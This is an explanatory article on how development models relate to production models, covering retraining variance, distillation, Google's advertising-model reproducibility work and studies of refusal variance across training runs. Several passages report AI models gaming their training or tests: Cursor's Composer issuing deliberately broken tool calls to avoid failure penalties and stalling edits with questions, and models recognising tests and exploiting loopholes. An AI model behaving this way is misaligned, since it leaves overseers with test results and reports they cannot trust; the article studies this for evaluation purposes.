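# Development models and production models: why they are trained separately and how well one predicts the other

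## What development and production models are, and why they are often separate

A development model is a machine-learning model that its developer builds, experiments on and tests before release. A production model serves real users, for example by answering questions in a chatbot, ranking adverts on a page or flagging suspicious payments at a bank. Sometimes they are the same model, but often the developer tests one and releases another. Regulators, business customers and the developer's own safety staff then have to judge how far the test results apply to the released model.

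Models of this kind consist mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how an input becomes an output. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how the model answers and behaves. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), a paper on cheaper AI, describes post-training as adapting the model to human preferences, safety constraints and, increasingly, particular skills. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints or snapshots. Google's engineering course *Production ML systems* recommends being able to return to an earlier snapshot in case a faulty job or corrupted data spoils the training. One training run can produce many checkpoints, and "the model" may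 refer to any of them.

### Four routes from development to production

The most direct approach is to release the same weights that were tested. Even then, what users get can differ from what was tested, because users reach a model through a serving system, which includes the hardware, software, settings and standing instructions around it. The test laboratory may have used a different setup.

A developer can also keep training a model after testing it. For example, it might test a checkpoint in March, continue post-training through April, and release the resulting model in May. The released model is a later version of the tested checkpoint, but nobody ran the March tests on it.

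Another route is conversion, which changes a model's form while aiming to preserve its behaviour. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on fewer chips and costs less to run. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model (the "student") on the outputs of a larger one (the "teacher"). Engineers may also reimplement a model by rewriting it in another programming language for the machines that will run it.

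Finally, a developer can train a new model with the same code and settings on the same or similar data. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, so the new model ends up with different weights from the tested one, as Google found with its advertising models.

How much each of these routes changes the weights is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's behaviour. A second run of the same recipe replaces every weight but is meant to produce the same behaviour, while a few days of extra post-training may barely move the weights and yet deliberately change what the model refuses to do.

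### Why developers keep the two apart

Running cost and speed are the most familiar reasons for keeping the two models separate. In July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42 and reaching the gold-medal standard. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes the version later released to subscribers as a variation of that model. The original takes hours to work through a hard problem, while the variation is faster and reaches bronze level on the same olympiad. "Variation" could mean different weights, less computing time per problem, or both. The research group Epoch AI tested the public version and warned in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* that it was not the model with the gold-medal score.

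In image and video generation, developers know in advance what they must give up for speed, so they plan for a separate production model from the start. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, examined ten technical reports on leading systems and found an explicit distillation stage in six of them. For the other four, developers either released distilled checkpoints without the recipe or gave less detail about how they gained speed. Commercial systems now aim to produce a large image in under a second, and the recipes in the survey make generation roughly four to more than ten times faster. The teacher in such a pipeline is a development model because it exists to train the model that users get. Distillation can also degrade properties that the headline score doesn't measure. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) names calibration (how well a model's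 confidence matches its accuracy) and the boundary between what the model answers and what it refuses, and calls for developers to report such losses for the use they intend.

Other models become outdated as the data changes. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) covers 25 product configurations at the manufacturer Bosch over five years. Each new configuration brought data that the existing model had never seen, while the old configurations stayed in operation. Such factories often can't retrain a model from scratch on all the data because their machines generate too much to keep. Updating the model with methods that protect its earlier learning cut the cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives. A test result from the first year therefore describes a model that has since changed and may now perform worse on the older products.

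A less visible reason for the separation is how data scientists use their data. Suppose a bank has 100,000 labelled payments. Its staff train candidate models on 80,000 of them, score the candidates on the other 20,000 and pick the best design. They then retrain that design on all 100,000, because more examples usually make a better model. The grid-search tool in scikit-learn, a widely used free library, takes this last step by default. No unseen payments remain for scoring the final model, so the bank estimates its accuracy from the score of the version trained on 80,000, which is never put into production.

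Product features and safety measures also make production models differ from development models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The test results therefore caused the difference between what the companies tested and what they released. Simpler additions are also common. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) spoke to an engineer whose customer-service chatbot sometimes quoted opening hours it had no way of knowing. Instead of retraining it, the engineer's team added a filter that blocks suggested replies containing a time of day. Testing the model without the filter would have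 found a fault that customers never saw, and might have missed any replies the filter wrongly blocked.

Using separate models also helps developers keep the release candidate away from the tests used to judge it. Suppose twenty variants of a model each have a true accuracy of 80 per cent on some class of questions, and all are scored on 1,000 of them. Chance moves each score by a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 82.4 per cent on average, despite being no better than the rest. Training on the test questions distorts scores even more. Beginners in the field learn that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin", as the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026, quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Careful developers therefore experiment on development models and test the release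 candidate only once on a set of questions they have held back.

### What practitioners say about the handover

Three interview studies describe how ordinary organisations get from a development model to a production model. The interviewees mostly worked on smaller predictive models, for tasks such as credit risk or ad ranking, rather than on the large language models that came later.

Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised*, interviewed 17 people at ING, a global bank based in Europe, and found three patterns of deployment:

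- A specialist team builds a prototype, and a separate engineering team reimplements it in a form that can handle the bank's full workload. Sometimes there is no choice, as when the prototype is in the language Python and the production system needs Java.
- A specialist team exports the finished model as a file, and a partly automated system packages and deploys it without changing it.
- One team, with software engineers among its members, both creates the model and takes it into production.

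Only the rewriting pattern replaces the model's code, but differences between development and production remained even when the code was unchanged. One interviewee at ING had seen different hardware and platform settings cause different behaviour or errors. For example, the production machine may have less memory than the one used for training. Two others stressed that data must be prepared the same way in both places, which is hard because live data is messier than the data used for training and testing. The best-scoring model may not reach production at all. One data scientist said that over-complex models tend to be "too slow or too hard to explain", and the bank's risk rules accept only models whose decisions staff can explain.

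*Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) gives an example of what can go wrong in a rewrite. Between November 2019 and July 2020, Lewis and colleagues held 20 interviews with data scientists, software engineers and operations staff, and collected 140 cases in which one group's wrong assumption about part of a system had caused trouble. A software engineer described "weird failures" after moving prototypes from the statistical language R into other languages, which turned out to be caused by slight differences in how R and Python handle decimal numbers. The 140 cases don't show how often rewrites fail, because Lewis and colleagues asked for examples of trouble and kept only those that better communication would have prevented.

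The title of the study by Shankar and colleagues has become something of a slogan, and it comes from a remark by one engineer at a large cloud-computing company. The study interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in the academic year 2021–2022, and the other interviews support the remark. Ten of the 18 worked at organisations that release a new model in stages, first to test machines or a small share of customers and then to more, with an evaluation at each stage. These evaluations would be hard to justify if offline tests were enough. Four engineers said that a large gap between accuracy in testing and accuracy just after release was a typical symptom of a bug. Another had to wait at least two weeks to learn how a model was doing on live data, and sometimes never found out.

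Shankar and colleagues also found that retraining schedules ranged from hourly to every few months. None of the engineers reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval, and one described it as "finger to the wind". When retraining is frequent, each production model is one of a long series, and the engineers test and trust the process that produces the models rather than any single model.

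These samples are small, and the researchers found many of their subjects through professional contacts and recommendations. The samples are enough to show that the gap between test and production exists and to identify several ways it arises, but not to estimate how large it usually is.

### Fixed weights, and models that keep learning

Most large language models in public use do not learn while people use them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. To update a model, developers gather feedback, then train, test and release a new version. When a chatbot recalls a user's name from last week, the name comes from a stored note, and the model's weights have not changed.

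If a model's weights are frozen, an outside institute's findings about them still apply after release and hold until the next update. Under continual learning, the weights change during use, so the test covers only the model's starting point. The Oxford essay gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Many of the people who object to its refusals are legitimate security professionals, so over thousands of conversations the training signal favours refusing less, and the original test no longer describes when it refuses. This could happen without an attacker or a careless developer. Continuous testing would create another problem, because a model that learns from being tested may learn to pass tests.

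Training a model while it is in use poses practical problems. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn new material (catastrophic forgetting), and this could also erode safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds poisoning (users deliberately feeding a model bad examples) and the difficulty of auditing and undoing changes, and describes these obstacles as a problem of trust as well as tools.

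At least one company, Cursor, trains a production model on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the training of this model, Composer, which is part of Cursor's code editor, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from real sessions, turns users' responses into a reward signal and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new checkpoint if nothing has got significantly worse. Cursor says an earlier model, Tab, which suggests code as the user types, needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and gather data for the next step. In a comparison on live users, training Composer this way raised the share of its edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 per cent and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages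 by 3.13 per cent.

Technically, this is still a cycle of training, freezing, evaluating and deploying, but a very fast one. If Cursor released a checkpoint at every opportunity, a month-long safety evaluation would finish about 140 checkpoints after the one it started with. The training also produced behaviour that nobody had asked for. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. At another point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, and the rate of editing fell. Cursor caught this second problem by monitoring the live product.

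Composer does not fit well into a scheme in which development ends before production begins. *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a more useful way to describe such cases by separating three properties that people usually treat as one: whether the weights are changing, whether mistakes have serious consequences, and whether the inputs are like those seen in training. Composer's weights change as in training, but its mistakes affect real people's code. A commenter on the essay argued for keeping a distinct test phase between training and deployment, with fixed weights and no contact with the outside world, and against giving it up quietly.

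### The inference from test to release

Suppose that a development model refuses 99 per cent of requests for malicious software in a test, and that its developer concludes that the production model will refuse about as many in use. The conclusion needs three premises:

1. The tests measured the development model correctly.
2. The production model resembles the development model in the respects that matter.
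3. Real use resembles the tests.

Each of the three can fail on its own. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all three would hold about 73 per cent of the time.

It has become harder to assume that tests measure models correctly. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is now more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A measured refusal rate of 99 per cent may therefore hold only when the model recognises that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) looks for this by counting, in both safety tests and real traffic, how often the model Beam stated outright that it was being tested. The rates were about the same, except in a test of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its refusals). This is mildly reassuring, although the report notes that a model can recognise a test without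 saying so.

Each of the four routes can make the production model differ from the development model, and outsiders can rarely check whether the two still resemble each other. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine label their models with dates or version numbers, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one in its safety documents. A label can also stay the same while the model changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 while moving the label through several versions of the underlying model. Other parts of a service can change unannounced too. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish changes to the model itself from changes to the system around it, such as filters and standing instructions,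 and from differences between the chatbot and the programming interface through which other software reaches the model. Their evidence shows that a customer would have trouble finding out if a company swapped a tested model for a worse one, not that any of the nine did so.

Which respects count as "the respects that matter" depends on what the model is being used to study. A compressed copy might match its original on mathematics but differ on refusals, so it could stand in for the original in tests of mathematics but not in tests of refusals. Releasing the tested weights unchanged secures most of this premise but leaves the other two as doubtful as before.

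OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) observes that developers usually write or select test prompts to be difficult, severe or hostile. The failure rate in a test may therefore differ from the rate among ordinary users. Realistic tests are also hard to build. Jackson and colleagues found it far easier to imitate the computer Composer works on than the person giving it instructions.

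## Google's advertising models: the same recipe trained twice

Google's engineers found that training a model again from the same recipe could undo the result of a successful test. The model estimates how likely a person is to click on an advert on Google's search page. For the search "yarn for sale", it might give one shop's advert a 15.3 per cent chance and another's 10.4 per cent. An auction combines these estimates with the advertisers' bids to decide which adverts appear and what a click costs. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with billions of weights that learned from more than a hundred billion examples. Many dozens of engineers could work on such a model at once, and they treated any accuracy gain above 0.1 per cent as significant.

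An engineer with a new design would train an experimental version, check its accuracy on logged searches and, if it looked promising, try it on live traffic. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (Shamir and Lin, 2022) explained that even if this version did well, the same design could do badly when Google trained it again for production. Anil and colleagues likewise warned that gains "may disappear" at this point. *Reproducibility in Deep Learning and Smooth Activations*, Shamir and Lin's 2022 post on Google's research blog, called it "not uncommon" for measurements to change between testing and deployment. Neither paper names a launch that failed or counts the failures, so they establish that the problem recurred but not how much damage it did.

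The problem was hard to avoid because the gains were so small. Suppose a new design is no better than the old one, but random variation between training runs gives its measured gain a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent. About one such design in six will show a gain above 0.2 per cent, twice Google's threshold. When the design is trained again, its expected gain is zero. Releasing the trial version itself would preserve the lucky result only until the next retraining.

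### Why identical recipes diverge

Training a deep network, which is a model built from layers of simple units, means searching for weights that give a low error. In a network with billions of weights, many different sets of weights will usually do about equally well on average but give different answers on individual cases. *Anti-Distillation* (Shamir and Coviello, 2020), an earlier Google paper, noted that older linear models disagreed far less.

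Two runs of one recipe come apart roughly as follows:

1. The random starting weights put the two runs in different places from the outset.
2. Many chips share the work, and small variations in their timing change the order in which the system processes examples and applies updates. Computers also round numbers off, so even the order of an addition matters. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to a very slightly different total if the computer adds the last two numbers first.
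3. Small differences early in training change the direction of later updates. Google's networks used ReLU, a rule by which a unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. The slope of this rule jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If a unit's input is just below zero in one run and just above it in the other, the example changes that unit's weights only in the second run. Other units then adjust to compensate, and the runs move further apart.
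4. Each run settles on a solution near the path it happened to take. Both solutions may have the same average accuracy.

Shamir and Lin found that the differences between the two models do not shrink as the number of training examples grows.

Anil and colleagues give an example of two models that are hard to tell apart during training. One learns from many cases in which good adverts appeared at the top of the page, and wrongly attributes the clicks to position. The other starts with the few cases in which good adverts appeared lower down, and correctly attributes the clicks to something else, such as how well the advert fits the search. Both models give these adverts the same estimates. In production, the first model will probably lead Google to show fewer adverts, because it undervalues good ones in low positions.

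### Measuring the gap with two models

Google mostly judged its models by their average scores. Each model trained on the logs once, in roughly chronological order, and engineers scored its prediction on each example just before it trained on that example. The average is precise because it covers a huge number of examples. But two models trained the same way can have the same average and still disagree on individual adverts, for example if one predicts too high on the first advert and too low on the second, and the other does the reverse.

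Relative prediction difference makes such disagreements visible. Take N examples, and let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' predictions for one of them. The formula is:

Δ = (1/N) × Σ |p₁ − p₂| / ((p₁ + p₂)/2)

For each example, this divides the gap between the two predictions by their mean. It then averages the results over all the examples.

Suppose the first model predicts click rates of 0.10 for advert A and 0.12 for advert B, while the second predicts 0.12 for A and 0.10 for B. Each model's average prediction is 0.11. If people click on each advert 11 per cent of the time, the models are also equally accurate. But their predictions for each advert differ by 0.02, so Δ is 0.02 divided by 0.11, or about 18 per cent. The models also rank the adverts in opposite orders, so with equal bids and room for one advert, the first would show B and the second would show A.

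Dividing by the mean matters because click rates are usually low. A gap of 0.02 triples a prediction of 0.01 but barely changes a prediction of 0.80. The formula does not use the actual clicks, so it measures agreement, not accuracy. It also does not account for ranking. If the second model had predicted 0.12 for A and 0.144 for B, Δ would still be about 18 per cent, even though both models would rank B first.

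Ideally, engineers would train many copies of a design and measure how much they differ. Shamir and Coviello trained 20 copies of each design for a small experiment on handwritten digits, but only two on Google's advert data, which had hundreds of billions of examples. A second training run is expensive, but it can expose an unreliable design before users encounter it. Shamir and Lin defend using only two copies on the grounds that different pairs of the same model usually gave roughly the same difference. They also report that this difference was strongly correlated with instability in live results, but give no figures for the correlation.

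### How deployment widens the gap

Once in use, twin models stop learning from the same data. In the example above, the first model shows B, so Google gets evidence about whether people click on B but not A, while the second provides evidence only about A. Each model then trains on the results of its own selections, so the two models' estimates move further apart and their next selections of adverts differ more. Shamir and Coviello described this drift in 2020, and both 2022 papers repeat the warning. Comparing the models on a fixed set of past searches cannot detect the drift, because both models get the same examples.

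Live trials can mislead for a different reason. Companies usually run an experimental model alongside the existing one, and both may learn from the same pool of user behaviour. When they do, the new model's result depends partly on data generated by the existing model, which is no longer running after a full launch. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. Because of it, a gain measured in the trial could vanish after launch even if training involved no randomness.

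The evidence comes from an experiment on a large live recommender, in which some countries received an algorithm that favoured recent content and others kept the old one. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, Brennan and colleagues found more engagement with the content the new algorithm favoured where users' past viewing overlapped more with that of the countries on the new algorithm. One would expect this if data from the new algorithm had influenced the old one's recommendations.

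*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that, in a simplified recommender, shared data can even reverse the result of a trial. This happens when the worse algorithm explores too little, always repeating the option that has done best so far. Alone, it can get stuck on a poor option. In a trial, it learns from the other algorithm's experiments without having to try less promising options itself, and can then perform better than the other algorithm. Li and colleagues suggest that companies expanding a trial gradually check whether overall results get worse as more users move to the apparent winner. If they do, the trial has probably favoured the wrong algorithm.

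Keeping the two sets of data separate would remove the interference but leave each algorithm with less to learn from. Brennan and colleagues warn that this loss can hurt one algorithm more than the other and so bias the comparison again. Work on the problem continues, including *BAFF* (2026), which concerns trials in real-time advert auctions.

### Google's remedies

The simplest idea, giving both runs the same starting weights, did not work. In Shamir and Coviello's test on advert data, the two models still differed by 11.25 per cent because the order of examples and updates varied between runs. Engineers could in principle fix that order as well, but Shamir and Lin rule this out for datasets this large.

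Google also rejected warm starts, in which a new model begins from the weights of an old one. A warm start would probably make the two models' predictions more similar, because the new model would tend to settle near the old one's solution. But if the old solution is bad, the new model would inherit it. Warm starts are also of limited use for a new design, since some of its weights may have no counterpart in the old model.

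Ensembles worked better. An ensemble trains several networks from different starting weights and averages their predictions, so that some of their errors cancel out. If the errors of three networks are independent, averaging should shrink the difference between two ensembles by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of three. Shamir and Coviello's results fit this almost exactly: the difference was 11.25 per cent for single networks and 6.5 per cent for three-network ensembles. In the production system described in the 2022 papers, the difference fell by less, from 17 per cent to 12 per cent.

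Shamir and Coviello introduced anti-distillation, which adds a penalty to training when the predictions of an ensemble's networks rise and fall together. This pushes the networks towards different solutions, so their average depends less on where any one network ended up. Anil and colleagues report that in production it lowered the difference from 12 to 10 per cent without loss of accuracy. In the earlier experiments, a strong penalty lowered the difference to 2.66 per cent but raised the main measure of error by 4.66 per cent.

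However, maintaining ensembles took a lot of resources. Most of the weights in these models sit in large tables that turn words and other features into numbers. Each network in an ensemble generally needs its own copies of these tables, which slows training. To keep the total computation the same, engineers must make each network narrower, and Anil and colleagues found that such ensembles were less accurate than one larger network.

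Google was able to return to single networks by using SmeLU, an activation function that replaces the sharp corner in ReLU with a curve. For an input x and a chosen width β, the output is 0 below −β, x above β, and (x + β)²/4β in between. The slope rises steadily from 0 to 1, so a small difference between runs no longer switches a unit's updates on or off. In one system, Shamir and Lin measured a prediction difference of 7.5 per cent for a single SmeLU network, which was as accurate as the ensemble. In another system, the prediction difference fell from 20 to 10 per cent.

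Choosing β is a compromise, because a wide curve makes the runs more alike but makes it harder for the model to distinguish good adverts from bad ones. Shamir and Lin add that the benefit disappears when runs start from very different weights or shuffle the data too much. Fixed starting weights, which failed on their own, therefore help when combined with SmeLU.

The papers report these relative prediction differences on advert data:

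| Version of the model | Shamir and Coviello | Anil and colleagues | Shamir and Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with ReLU | 11.25% | 17% | 17% |
| Three-part ensemble | 6.5% | 12% | 12% |
| Ensemble with anti-distillation | 2.66% to 6.12%, depending on the penalty | 10% | not given |
| Single network with SmeLU | not given | below 10% | 7.5% |

Google's last remedy, bias constraints, targets live results instead of individual predictions. Anil and colleagues chose unusual groups of examples, such as good adverts shown at the bottom of the page, and added a training term that pushes the average error in each group towards zero. A model that attributes every click to position underestimates good adverts in low positions, so this term penalises it. Training is then more likely to produce a model that attributes clicks to the quality of the advert, however the run began.

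To test the constraints, Google trained the model twice and deployed both versions under similar conditions. The difference in how many adverts they showed above the results of each search, which Anil and colleagues call ads-per-query churn, was 85 per cent smaller than for the original model. Training error rose by only 0.03 per cent. The 85 per cent is a reduction in the difference between live outcomes, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table. The constraints did not fix the disagreement between individual predictions, but two models can disagree about many individual adverts and still show nearly the same number of them. With the constraints, Google could halve the number of networks in its ensemble and keep live results just as reproducible.

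### Later reports from Airbnb, Pinterest and Meta

In *Multi-objective Learning to Rank by Model Distillation* (2024), Tang, He and colleagues at Airbnb repeatedly trained a search-ranking model on the same data with different random starting weights. They found a relative prediction difference of 40.7 per cent using Google's formula. The search results had a change rate of 77 per cent on a measure that compares the order of two lists.

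Tang and colleagues then distilled the scores of earlier models into new ones, which also learned from real bookings. The change rate fell to 36 per cent, but the prediction difference fell only to 0.363, so the order of the results had become much steadier although the predictions still differed widely. Like a warm start, distillation ties a new model to an old one, but it passes on predictions instead of weights, so the two need not share a design. It carries a similar risk, because a poor teacher model could pass on its faults, as Shamir and Lin had already cautioned. Airbnb's live trial found no harm to bookings or other business measures, but the team had tested only two rounds of distillation and planned further trials.

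Pinterest required any change to the model behind its home page to give consistent results when the model was retrained. In *Improving feature interactions at Pinterest under industry constraints*, Malreddy, Lawhon and colleagues (2024) trained each design repeatedly and measured how much one score varied between runs. The score was based on how many of the images that users saved were among the top three recommendations. Two of the seven designs, DeepLight and DHEN, failed the requirement. Because the score is an average, a design could pass even if its runs recommended different images to the same person. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) reports this pattern, with average scores that almost always differed by less than 1 per cent between two runs but rankings that differed considerably.

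Meta's engineers studied a related instability within a single model. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* that an exact copy of an advert could get a different prediction from the original because it had a new ID number. The system assigned ID numbers at random to shared rows in a table of learned values, so the copy could pick up values that unrelated adverts had shaped. Like Google, they divided the gap between two predictions by their mean, but the predictions came from one model scoring two copies of an advert rather than two models scoring the same advert. Adding IDs based on an advert's content cut the average difference by 43 per cent.

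In *LLM Retrieval for Stable and Predictable Ad Recommendations*, a second team at Meta (Sunkara, Karuppusamy and colleagues, 2026) ran slightly altered copies of adverts live and compared how many purchases or other desired actions each version brought in. They subtracted from each gap the amount that chance could plausibly explain. For a pair with 100 actions each, they subtracted about 16.5 per cent, so a gap of 20 per cent counted as 3.5 per cent. Using a language model to find similar adverts reduced the overall difference by 8.62 per cent. The team observed that the industry still paid little attention to measuring predictability, especially in advertising.

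## Retraining experiments: equal accuracy, different behaviour

Google's advertising models influenced the data they learned from, so disagreements between two versions had several causes. Laboratory experiments can separate these causes. In some, researchers train a model several times with the same design, settings and dataset, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. In others, they change only the sample of training data.

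### Churn and its bounds

For models that choose among fixed answers, the usual measure is churn, the share of inputs on which two models answer differently. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90 and 91 per cent. Churn can be as low as 1 per cent, if the second gets right everything the first did and another 1 per cent of inputs. It can be as high as 19 per cent, if the first fails on 10 per cent of inputs and the second on a different 9 per cent. With two possible answers and independent errors, it would be 17.2 per cent.

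The same reasoning applies to any pair of models. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so if e₁ and e₂ are their error rates:

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ churn ≤ e₁ + e₂

Two models that are each 98 per cent accurate can differ on at most 4 per cent of inputs, while two that are each 70 per cent accurate can differ on up to 60 per cent. Accuracy alone does not show how often a given pair differs within these limits. Churn counts only changed answers, whereas relative prediction difference measures changes in the probabilities behind them.

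Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained an image classifier ten times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was about 76 per cent in every run, but two runs gave different answers for 15.2 per cent of the test images on average. Most of these disagreements were over images that the first run got wrong. The second run gave a different answer for 45 per cent of those images, but for only 6 per cent of the images that the first run got right.

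The team also tried to remove the randomness, using a smaller network and dataset. With nothing fixed, churn was about 8 per cent. Fixing both the starting weights and the order of examples reduced it to zero on ordinary processors, but it was still 3.7 per cent on graphics chips, which most developers use for training. The chips' arithmetic varied slightly, as it did at Google, and this made the weights of supposedly identical runs diverge within 100 steps.

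### Equal test scores, unequal results under stress

Whether churn matters depends on which answers change. It is more worrying when models that do equally well on data like the training data behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many such models. Copies from an underspecified recipe learn different shortcuts, but the ordinary test does not reveal the difference. A fault in the data, by contrast, can lead every copy to the same shortcut. If every photograph of a cancerous mole included a surgeon's ink mark, every copy of a model would probably learn to look for ink.

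The researchers, most of them at Google, trained copies that differed only in their randomness, checked that the copies scored about the same on an ordinary test, and then gave them stress tests:

| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers (ResNet-50) | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | pixelated images: 19.7% accuracy, standard deviation 2.4 points |
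| 30 larger image classifiers (BiT) | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | pixelated images: 55.5% accuracy, standard deviation 0.8 points |
| 100 language models that work out whom a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | correlation between the model's gender associations and real employment figures: 0.26 to 0.51 |

Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped much, because that score was only weakly related to performance on corrupted images.

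D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their results varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies whose stated probabilities were equally reliable on the familiar cameras differed markedly on the new one. A hospital that tested one copy on familiar cameras and installed the other would have had no warning of this difference. The evidence from ten copies of a skin-disease model was weaker. Accuracy seemed to vary more between copies for two skin types, but chance could easily explain one of those results.

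The language models were versions of BERT, an early model with 340 million weights. The team trained it from scratch five times and adapted each copy to the pronoun task 20 times. The resulting models differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes, by about as much as earlier researchers had found across different kinds of model. Models adapted from the same copy tended to resemble one another, so some of the difference came from the first stage of training.

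These experiments date from 2020 and 2021, and their models are tiny by current standards. A later study also limits what one can conclude from them. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The run that scored highest on the first half did no better than average on the second, so most of the variation in scores came from the choice of test images. From 1,000 ImageNet runs, Jordan estimated that the models' true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.034 percentage points. The standard deviation was 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects, which differ from the training photographs.

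A retrained model is a very good substitute for the tested one if a developer cares only about average accuracy on familiar inputs. It is less dependable for individual answers and unfamiliar inputs.

### Repeated training of language models

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) published *PolyPythias*, which contains ten runs of pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average scores were mostly stable across runs. Two runs of the largest model were outliers, and sudden jumps in training error had distinguished them before anyone tested them.

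Individual answers were less stable. On multiple-choice questions, runs of the same recipe ended with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. If chance alone would produce the same answer a quarter of the time, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time. Models this small often guess, however, so stronger models might agree more.

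Refusals are closer to what safety testers care about. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models with a billion weights each. They took 25 sets of pretraining data, used three pretraining runs for each, and gave every resulting model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then sampled 20 answers from each model to about 3,200 harmful requests and measured how often it refused each one. After correcting for the randomness of sampling, they correlated the refusal rates of each pair of models:

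- Models from the same pretraining run, with separate safety training, had a correlation of 0.984.
- Models from different pretraining runs on the same data had a correlation of 0.811.
- Models from different pretraining runs on different data had a correlation of 0.779.

Repeating only the safety training hardly changed which requests a model refused, while repeating the pretraining changed it considerably. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run on their own machines with the original seed, the new models matched the original only slightly better than models trained with a new seed.

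Two models can be perfectly correlated even if one is always 10 points less likely to refuse than the other. Chang and colleagues also attributed 49 per cent of the variation in models' average refusal rates to the pretraining data, 32 per cent to the pretraining run and 19 per cent to the order of examples in post-training.

Two studies of post-training suggest how large such shifts can be:

- Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small public models further on harmless questions and answers, using five seeds for each dataset. Every version became more willing to meet unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model met either 73 or 82 per cent of them depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.
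- *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds in the safety training of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The seeds differed by up to 8 percentage points in how often the model refused harmless questions but by at most 2.3 points in how often it gave unsafe answers.

The size of the effect therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the training recipe. Fraser and colleagues' result is partly due to random word sampling, because the same model can refuse a request one time and comply the next.

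None of these experiments involves a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The largest model tested has 8 billion weights, and the measurements cover refusals and unsafe answers, not honesty or evaluation awareness. Chang and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Leading developers rely on it heavily, and it could make repeated runs diverge more, since each run learns from different attempts. The 0.984 figure is therefore weak evidence about how closely two post-training runs of a frontier model would match. Frontier developers could measure this by repeating only the post-training.

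### The retraining baseline

Since two runs of one recipe can differ this much, a difference between a development model and a production model is hard to interpret without a retraining baseline. To get one, the developer trains the development model at least twice with the same recipe and measures how much the copies differ. The developer then compares that with the gap between the development and production models on the same inputs.

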